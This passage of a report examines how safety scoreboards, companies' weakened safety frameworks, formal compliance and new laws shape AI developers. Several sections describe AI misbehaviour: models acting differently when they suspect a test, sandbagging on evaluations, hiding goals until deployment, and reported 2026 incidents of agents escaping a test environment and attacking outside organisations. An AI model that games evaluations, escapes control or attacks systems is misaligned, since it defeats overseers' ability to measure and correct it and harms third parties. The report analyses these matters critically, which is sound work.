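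### Weakened promises to pause

Some safety frameworks included a promise to stop developing or releasing models if the company could not make them safe enough. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises by June 2026.

Anthropic has explained its decision in the most detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from an AI developer. The policy listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

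One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

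Anthropic also argued that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, so a company that declared a dangerous threshold had been reached could not count on them to make its rivals act. Some safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to build. For example, the highest security standard proposed by the research organisation RAND is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, but RAND says it is not currently achievable.

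Competition was the underlying worry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add another reason from Anthropic's side: the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

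The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards, but protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it will also publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Outside experts will review these reports only in certain circumstances.

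Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note that the original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic did little to correct people who believed the promise was unconditional. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

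Williams and Freund were also critical at first, because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They later viewed the change more favourably because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. This is a fair defence of the company's candour, but a promise can influence a company even if it might eventually break it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original aims was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic says this worked, and that the need to comply pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

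The other three companies also loosened their commitments or made them depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would announce the change publicly. The institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the commitments to pause that its earlier frameworks contained, and that Meta had backtracked too. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested that no single company could slow down without government involvement. The institute's report does not give Meta's reasons.

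A scoreboard did not prevent any of this, and it barely hurt the companies' grades. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic kept its overall C+ and still had the best safety framework grade, a B-. The rest of the framework may have deserved that grade. But a company looking only at its grades would have learned that it could drop its most demanding promise and stay in first place.

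### Two frameworks compared line by line

SaferAI's study offers a more precise measurement. xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could apply the same 65 criteria to the old and new versions. xAI's versions date from February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind's from February and September 2025.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
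|---|---|---|
| xAI | Commits to having outside experts test its safeguards | Says only that it may give outside experts unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration | Refers to acceleration from "historical rates" |
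| Google DeepMind | Lists the evidence it will use to monitor models after release | Mentions monitoring without listing the evidence |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal bodies that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Has no provision for comparing its risks with competitors' | May justify a release by how little risk it adds to competitors' models |

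Each of these changes lowered the company's score on at least one criterion. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned that the old promise was a mistake or no longer wanted to keep it. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which did give an explanation. They also caution that a company can simplify a document without changing what its staff do. xAI had labelled its February version a draft, so it may never have considered those promises final.

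The evidence that these two documents became weaker is strong, because the criteria stayed the same, but the evidence about why is much poorer. SaferAI had been publishing ratings since October 2024, so both companies could expect somebody to score the new text, and they weakened it anyway. One possible reason is legal caution. As legislators begin to hold companies to their own frameworks, their lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may".

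Google DeepMind's rewritten framework also added coverage of harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice had just listed as a risk that developers must address. Wan and colleagues consider this a sign of the code's influence. The same revision therefore included an improvement that probably came from a law and several retreats that the scoreboard recorded but did not prevent.

### Separating the effect of scores from the effect of laws

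Companies that had signed the code of practice scored about 11 points more in the 2025 Transparency Index than those that had not. But the code came out in July 2025, after the companies had written their reports, so Wan and colleagues doubt that it affected the scores. The companies that signed were probably already more open, or at least had more staff to write policies.

Laws will probably have a larger effect on the next edition. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Transparency Index team designed its 2025 indicators to match the EU's template. Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise as a result. Higher scores would be good for transparency, but they would be weak evidence that the index itself had influenced developers.

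A publisher could learn more by keeping a core of indicators unchanged from year to year and reporting separately on indicators that no law covers. The Transparency Index team could also run a small experiment when it sends companies their draft scores. It could raise a random half of each company's missing points first and the rest a few weeks later. If companies disclosed much more about the first half than the second during those weeks, the team's questions would be the only plausible reason. Companies could still respond on all 100 indicators before publication, and the process, which already takes a year, would take only a few weeks longer.

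## How scoring can produce compliance on paper

A scoreboard may lead a company to change its documents but not its conduct. This is formal compliance, in which the company meets only the wording of an indicator. Gaming is a broader term for raising a score by means that do not improve what the publisher wants to measure. Neither requires bad faith, because employees with 100 indicators and a deadline will tend to start with the ones they can finish.

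### When a measure becomes a target

Some indicators are most informative when no company is trying to satisfy them. In 2023, a company that wrote a safety framework was probably more worried about severe risks than one that didn't, so having a framework was some evidence of care. Once governments and scoreboard publishers began asking for frameworks, careless companies had a reason to write one too, so having one became weaker evidence of care.

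This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who studied Britain's attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes his conclusion that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A recent example is Kaplan's worry that developers would manipulate a limit based on perplexity.

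The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it measures. One of his examples was the share of reported crimes that the police solve. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or by offering a burglar leniency for confessing to other people's burglaries. The second method also lets the real culprits go free.

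*Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why an organisation might keep its official structure separate from its daily work. Schools, hospitals and companies need outsiders' confidence, and they gain it partly by having the departments and procedures that outsiders expect. But following all those procedures closely could interfere with the work. Organisations therefore let their daily work differ from their official procedures, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. These organisations keep their goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspections into a formality.

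Meyer and Rowan expect this to happen most where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is harder to tell how much a school has taught its pupils. AI safety is more like schooling. Meyer and Rowan also list safety departments among the units that companies value without being able to measure their contribution. Their paper is a theory with illustrations, so it does not show how common decoupling is.

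### Law schools and their rankings

Rankings can also change an organisation's real work for the worse. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how American law schools responded to the yearly ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*.

The ranking gave weight to students' scores on the law school admission test, so schools moved scholarship money from poorer applicants to those with high scores. It also counted how many graduates had jobs, so careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to ask whether they were working and less time helping students find work. Some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs. Others admitted students with low test scores as part-timers, because the magazine left part-time students out of the calculation.

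Meyer and Rowan's theory would suggest that a school could satisfy the magazine with paperwork and carry on as before. Espeland and Sauder instead found that the ranking changed admissions, budgets and staff's daily routines. An AI developer could likewise write documents that its engineers ignore, or it could move money and people towards whatever the scoreboard measures.

### English hospitals

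English hospital targets are a useful case because researchers documented both the improvements and the gaming. From 2001, the Department of Health rated each trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other health services) on about 50 kinds of targets and published the result as a number of stars. Managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. A few targets mattered most. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, an ambulance service that missed one of them by a wide margin got six penalty points, enough to leave it with no stars.

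| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| See emergency patients within four hours | The share waiting longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; by 2002–03 the worst reached nearly 70% | A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
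| Admit patients for planned treatment within 12 months | Almost nobody was waiting longer by March 2003 | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of the 41 trusts they checked |

Some of the gaming harmed patients. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward it. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital's figures could have been accurate, so false records, as in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, were only part of the problem.

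The improvements were probably real, though smaller than the official figures showed. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without star ratings, and in March 2003 between 10% and 22% of their patients on waiting lists had waited more than a year. In patient surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in emergency departments rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, but the official figure for the later year was 96%. *Space, place and (waiting) time* adds that waits fell with little increase in the amount of treatment, because hospitals treated the patients who had waited longest before more urgent cases.

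Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the reported success was genuine, because the government never systematically audited the data. Later judgements were more favourable. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having no doubt that the targets reduced waits.

AI developers face much weaker pressure than hospital managers did, so they have less reason either to cheat or to make the expensive improvements that some hospitals made. And patients care directly about waiting times, whereas few people would benefit from a safety framework that a company ignores.

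### Dividing a safety budget

A simple model shows how a company's score and its risk can rise together. Suppose a developer has $10 million a year for safety. It spends *d* million on documents and *p* million on protective work, such as testing models and securing their weights. The scoreboard's publisher can see the documents but only a little of the protective work:

Score = 8*d* + 2*p*

If documents do nothing to make the protective work better, let the yearly probability of a serious accident be:

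Risk = 24% ÷ *p*

The numbers are invented, but the formula is realistic in that cutting protective work does more damage when little of it is left.

Documents may also help. Writing down a test procedure can expose gaps in it, and a clear rule about who decides can save time in an emergency. To represent this, suppose that every million spent on documents beyond the first two makes the protective work more effective, by a quarter of its original effectiveness:

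Risk = 24% ÷ [*p* × (*d* + 2) ÷ 4]

| Documents | Protective work | Score | Risk if documents do not help | Risk if documents help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $8 million | 32 | 3% | 3% |
| $4 million | $6 million | 44 | 4% | 2.7% |
| $6 million | $4 million | 56 | 6% | 3% |
| $8 million | $2 million | 68 | 12% | 4.8% |

If documents don't help, moving money into them always raises both the score and the risk. By the last row, the score has more than doubled and the risk has quadrupled. If they do help, the first $2 million that the company moves raises its score and lowers its risk. The next $2 million brings the risk back to where it started, and moving more raises it above that level. The score rises by 12 points at every step, so an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell a useful step from a harmful one.

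The result also depends on the budget being fixed. If the company spent an extra $2 million on documents without changing its protective work, its score would rise from 32 to 48 and its risk would not increase. A scoreboard is therefore most likely to do harm at a company whose safety staff are overstretched, because the same people will have to fill in the forms.

A publisher can give protective work more weight only if it can see that work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published an economic model of this problem in 1991. As Bevan and Hood summarise it, neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion when important parts of the job go unmeasured. The model also implies that strong rewards can be worse than weak ones in such a job. The mild pressure from AI scoreboards therefore limits this kind of damage, as well as the good they can do.

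### Writing to the rubric

The easiest way to raise a score is to find out what the scorers look for and write it down. IBM, for instance, followed the Transparency Index's sample answers almost exactly. That did little harm, because the index measures disclosure and IBM disclosed the information. Copying the expected wording is a bigger problem when an indicator is meant to measure something other than the text.

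One of SaferAI's 65 criteria is "tone from the top", meaning whether a company's leaders show that they take risk seriously. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 10% for it and xAI 50%, partly because xAI's framework states that the company "seriously considers safety and security". The same sentence appears in the opening of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the version they scored. Nothing suggests that xAI wrote it to please SaferAI, but any company could easily add such a sentence, whatever its leaders think.

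xAI also got 75% for promising in its framework to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's panel, which looked at actual policies and at how companies had treated their staff, gave it an F for governance. Comparing a promise with what the company has done about it is one of the better defences against writing to the rubric, although it takes more work than reading the framework.

### Promising a process without its quality

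A company can also have the process an indicator requires but design it so that it rarely changes anything. Critics had been asking for numerical thresholds, and xAI's framework of August 2025 set one for dishonesty. Under the framework, xAI would release a model only if it lied on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK.

MASK puts a model in a situation where lying would be convenient. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the same question in a neutral setting. If the two answers contradict each other, the model has lied. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, which was low enough to pass.

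AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that even a much stricter limit would have been of little use. MASK tests whether a model will lie when its instructions encourage it to, but the more serious worry is a model that hides its own goals and behaves well until it is deployed. MASK also doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model could stay under the 50% limit and still seldom tell the truth under pressure. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time, and the rest of its answers were evasive or similar.

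A scoreboard that checks whether a process exists can easily miss how good the process is. SaferAI gave xAI 21% for analysing and evaluating risks, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Index's reviewers, who were free to judge quality, gave xAI's framework a D, Anthropic's a B- and Google DeepMind's a C, although they were reading later versions of the frameworks.

Meta's framework may set a threshold too high to matter. One of its scenarios is a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date defences. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for having a way to add new dangers to its list, but noted that the process starts only when a model can carry out a whole scenario. A model that did all but a few steps, leaving those to a human criminal, could be very dangerous without triggering the process.

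The same problem affects testing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities and conclude that their models are safe enough. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued in June 2025 that the companies usually did not explain why the results, which often looked strong, were reassuring. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports leave out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had. An indicator that checks only whether a company tested its model would give full credit for reports with these gaps.

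### Promises that a company cannot break

A promise is safest for a company if no conduct could violate it. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. OpenAI's framework makes its leaders responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. They could release a model that their own staff considered dangerous and still say they had followed the framework.

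Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure to decide whether to develop or release a model. They did much better on this than on most other criteria, probably because a company can describe its decision process without limiting its options. But none of the 12 promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Such a promise would be easy to check, and keeping it could embarrass the company.

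SaferAI gives vague wording less credit than firm wording, which should discourage vagueness. But xAI and Google DeepMind made their frameworks vaguer anyway, and a company that makes a firm promise risks publicly breaking it. If scorers reward specific promises but don't check whether companies keep them, a company's best strategy is to be specific about promises that are easy to keep and vague about hard ones. The Future of Life Institute reported something similar in July 2026: five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks with "weak teeth". Some still did not state clearly who decides.

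### Grok 4's missing system card

Companies can also publish their safety documents too late to be of much use. At the Seoul summit, xAI had agreed to be open about its models' abilities and risks, and its draft framework of February 2025 promised to share its test results. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no system card for Grok 4 or any earlier version. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. xAI's lateness was an extreme case of a common practice, as OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing their system cards.

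xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It contained information that outsiders could have used in July. On a test of practical virology problems, where human experts score 22%, one version of Grok 4 scored 60% and another 71%. xAI considered the model's biological abilities strong enough to need special filters.

The card reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of a large set of harmful requests, even when users tried to trick it. But AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out. It also found that, for up to about a week after the card appeared, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent. AI Lab Watch suggests that xAI may have tested only requests that openly stated a wish to do harm. The card describes the requests as showing clear criminal intent, which supports this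 explanation. If so, the figure could be accurate but provide little evidence of how the model responded to dangerous questions from ordinary users.

Two deletions made the documents less informative. The draft framework gave example numerical thresholds for hacking ability, which xAI removed from the August version. Grok 4's results were above those thresholds, although the draft did not make clear whether they applied before or after safeguards. The first version of the card had a paragraph on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had found that Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as could other leading models. xAI deleted the paragraph within two days and left the card's date unchanged. AI Lab Watch does not know why.

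A scoreboard that comes out once or twice a year will usually miss a six-week delay in publishing a model's card, because the card exists by the time the scorers look and the developer gets the points. A publisher could easily fix this by recording the number of days between the model's release and the card's.

### Models that suspect a test

Good test results are weak evidence of how a subject normally behaves if it behaves differently during the test. Some English hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their emergency waiting times. The hospitals did this deliberately, but an AI model may change its behaviour when it notices signs of a test even if nobody at the company wants it to.

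Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models that may be untrustworthy, argues that developers' alignment assessments are less reliable than their system cards and risk reports suggest. One reason is that the models probably recognize that they are being tested. Another is that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of whether it can misbehave undetected, making it look less dangerous than it is. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave just as well at other times, but the test alone cannot establish that.

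A made-up calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of the trials, the measured rate would be:

(90% × 1%) + (10% × 10%) = 1.9%

In real use, with no sign of a test, the model's misbehaviour rate would be 10%. A later version that recognised every test would score 1%, so the company would appear to have made progress even though the model was no safer. Kaplan acknowledged that this may partly explain why Anthropic's models with more pretraining had lower misbehaviour scores.

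When a model suspects it is being tested, its benchmark score is a weaker indicator of what it will choose to do outside the test, and this problem is likely to grow as models improve. It matters less for FAR.AI's attacks on safeguards, because a successful attack shows a real weakness whether or not the model suspected a test. For other tests, a publisher could print next to each score how often the model suspected it was being tested, and give less weight to scores where that rate is high.

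### Paperwork as a first step

Formal compliance can still lead to real change. A company that has to publish a system card needs people to run the tests and write up the results, who may then find problems and argue for fixing them. Meyer and Rowan themselves observe that a department gains power inside an organisation when it does well on measures that outsiders respect, even if those measures are largely for show. A safety team that a company set up for appearances could gain influence this way.

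Research on diversity programmes suggests that some kinds of paperwork change a company more than others. In 2006, the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly published a study of 708 American workplaces over three decades. Employers that made particular people responsible for diversity saw broader gains in diversity among their managers than employers that relied on training sessions. If AI companies are similar, scoring them on whether they have a named official with a budget and authority would be more useful than scoring them on whether they have a statement of values.

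Publishing promises also lets critics point out when developers break them. Nolan could report that xAI had broken its Seoul commitments because they were in writing, and xAI published a model card a month later. The criticism may have helped prompt the card, although EU rules for developers of general-purpose models had also taken effect on 2 August. Readers could then see how weak xAI's limit on dishonesty was by comparing the reported rate of 43% with the limit of 50%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) makes the general point that publishing results lets outsiders scrutinise the methods.

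In other cases, the first step had no lasting effect. In 1992, England adopted a public health strategy called Health of the Nation, with targets for conditions such as heart disease and cancer. According to *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health*, an independent evaluation found that the strategy's effect on policy documents peaked as early as 1993 and that its effect on local policy was negligible by 1997. Health authorities had more urgent concerns, such as waiting times and budgets. Gaming can also get worse over time; *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* reports that hospitals became more skilled at it the longer a target was in place.

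Outsiders therefore need evidence that would look different depending on whether the paperwork is leading to protective work or replacing it.

| Evidence | If paperwork is a first step | If paperwork is a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on testing and security | Grows along with the documents | Stays flat or shrinks |
| Later versions of a promise | Become more specific | Become vaguer |
| A bad test result | Sometimes delays or changes a release | Never affects a release |
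| Work that no scoreboard counts | Improves too | Stays the same or gets worse |
| Tests that the company did not expect | Give results close to the published ones | Give much worse results |

A delayed release would be especially strong evidence because, unlike a document, it costs the company money. Spending would also be informative, but companies rarely disclose it. Unexpected tests are probably the most practical option for outsiders. They work much like the surveys of English patients, which confirmed that waits had fallen but showed that the official figures exaggerated the improvement.

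xAI's record since Grok 4 is mixed. It published a model card for Grok 4.1 (2025) in November and a system card for Grok 4.20 (2026) the following April, so it now seems to have a routine for writing them. Five days after the date of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company issued a revision that openly listed corrections to several results, including the one for MASK. That is a clear improvement on the silent deletions of 2025. On the other hand, xAI describes the main purpose of its card for Grok 4.5 as detailing what the model can do and where it is most useful.

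xAI's documents have improved, but there is less evidence that its conduct has. In January 2026, after xAI had begun publishing cards, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" because of serious safety failures, poor age checks and failing content moderation. Those tests covered everyday harms more than the severe risks in xAI's framework. But in July the Future of Life Institute moved xAI down from fourth place to seventh and found no sign of a meaningful safety team.

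## What audits and legal duties add

Someone would need access to xAI's internal operations to find out whether its conduct has improved along with its documents. A scoreboard's publisher cannot demand that access, but some governments now can. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to question AI developers, test their models and fine them. California can fine developers that break their own safety frameworks, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors.

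### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Under Article 55, these developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

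These duties are broad, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the details. It directs the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, to aim for codes with clear objectives and, where appropriate, key performance indicators. Participating companies should report regularly on their actions and the results, and the AI Office should evaluate whether the code is working. This is close to the open method of coordination, except that a company that ignores the code still has to satisfy Article 55.

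The Commission published the code in July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees, among other things, to:

- write a safety framework, give it to the AI Office and keep a log explaining later changes
- cover at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control
- define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain which safeguards it will use
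- send the AI Office a report on each new model, with test results and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable
- have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is as safe as an earlier one or the company can find no qualified evaluator
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm

The code sets almost no numerical targets, although Article 56 refers to performance indicators. The full reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so scoreboard publishers may learn little from them. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which did not sign at all, has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

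### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use the formal powers only if those fail.

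The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to companies including some of the most advanced developers and covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Some of the questions resemble those in the Future of Life Institute's survey, but a company that gives the AI Office a false answer risks a fine.

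The AI Office made more requests after a series of accidents. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The AI Office questioned both companies in October and again in November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to begin that month or in January.

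The incidents exposed a weakness in the duty to report. A company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed, even if it faces a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that both companies had filed reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her explaining that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

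Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act's duties applied, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. The AI Office has few people to settle such questions. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, about a tenth as many as the nuclear industry's peer-review body.

### State laws in America

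California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to topics including thresholds for dangerous abilities and safeguards. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

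The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which covers the same ten topics and adds a yearly audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, a California state senator, put audits in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, then left them out of SB 53, which passed. Wiener expects audits to return under the next governor.

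| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a framework must contain | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | In force and enforceable | Measurable risk tiers and planned safeguards, for companies that sign the code | Evaluation of models, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | In force | The company's approach to listed topics | None required | $1 million per violation |
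| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much the same as in California | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Much the same as in California | Yearly audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The state penalties will therefore matter mainly through bad publicity, repeated violations or the cost of a court case.

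The state laws may also miss some important models. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Unless he left out computing that the laws count, such as reinforcement learning, those models fall outside the states' definition of a frontier model, however capable they are. The EU's lower threshold would cover more of them.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether a similar attack would count could depend on how the agents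 had evaded OpenAI's controls.

### Suing under older laws

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

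Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

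Private groups cannot enforce SB 53's rules on frameworks, but they too can try suing under the Unfair Competition Law. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under that law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals that would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models.

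### Why a vague framework is safer for the company

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise outside testers four weeks with each new model or to promise outside testing "where appropriate". It thinks there is a 20% chance that it will cut a test short this year, and a 50% chance that the state could then prove a violation. The fine is $1 million:

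Expected fine = chance of a breach × chance that the state proves it × fine

The firm promise carries an expected fine of 20% × 50% × $1 million = $100,000. The vague promise carries no expected fine, because the company can always say that a longer test was not appropriate.

Legislators can change this calculation by requiring every framework to state a definite testing period or by setting the period themselves. Under the first option, the vague wording would itself be a violation, which the state could prove perhaps 90% of the time.

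| What the law requires | Company promises four weeks | Company promises testing "where appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow your own framework | $100,000 | $0 |
| State a definite period and follow it | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Give outside testers four weeks | $100,000 | $100,000 |

In this invented example, the two remedies work differently. Requiring a definite period discourages vague wording, but the company could respond by promising only one day. If the law sets the period at four weeks, the company gains nothing from vague or unambitious wording. However, legislators may choose the wrong number, and a number that suits today's models could be out of date within a year.

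The three state laws mostly apply the weakest of these rules. They require a framework to cover certain topics, so a company can't leave out, say, the security of its model weights. But the company only has to describe its "approach" to each topic, and an approach can be vague. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

California requires companies to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to a framework. If xAI or Google DeepMind softened its framework's wording today, as each did in 2025, it would have to explain why. Company lawyers can probably write an acceptable explanation for most changes, but critics would at least learn about the change and could dispute the stated reason.

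The state laws also ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and Bonta's lawsuit shows that ordinary consumer law can punish misleading assurances. These rules discourage companies from claiming safeguards they do not have, but may also encourage them to say less.

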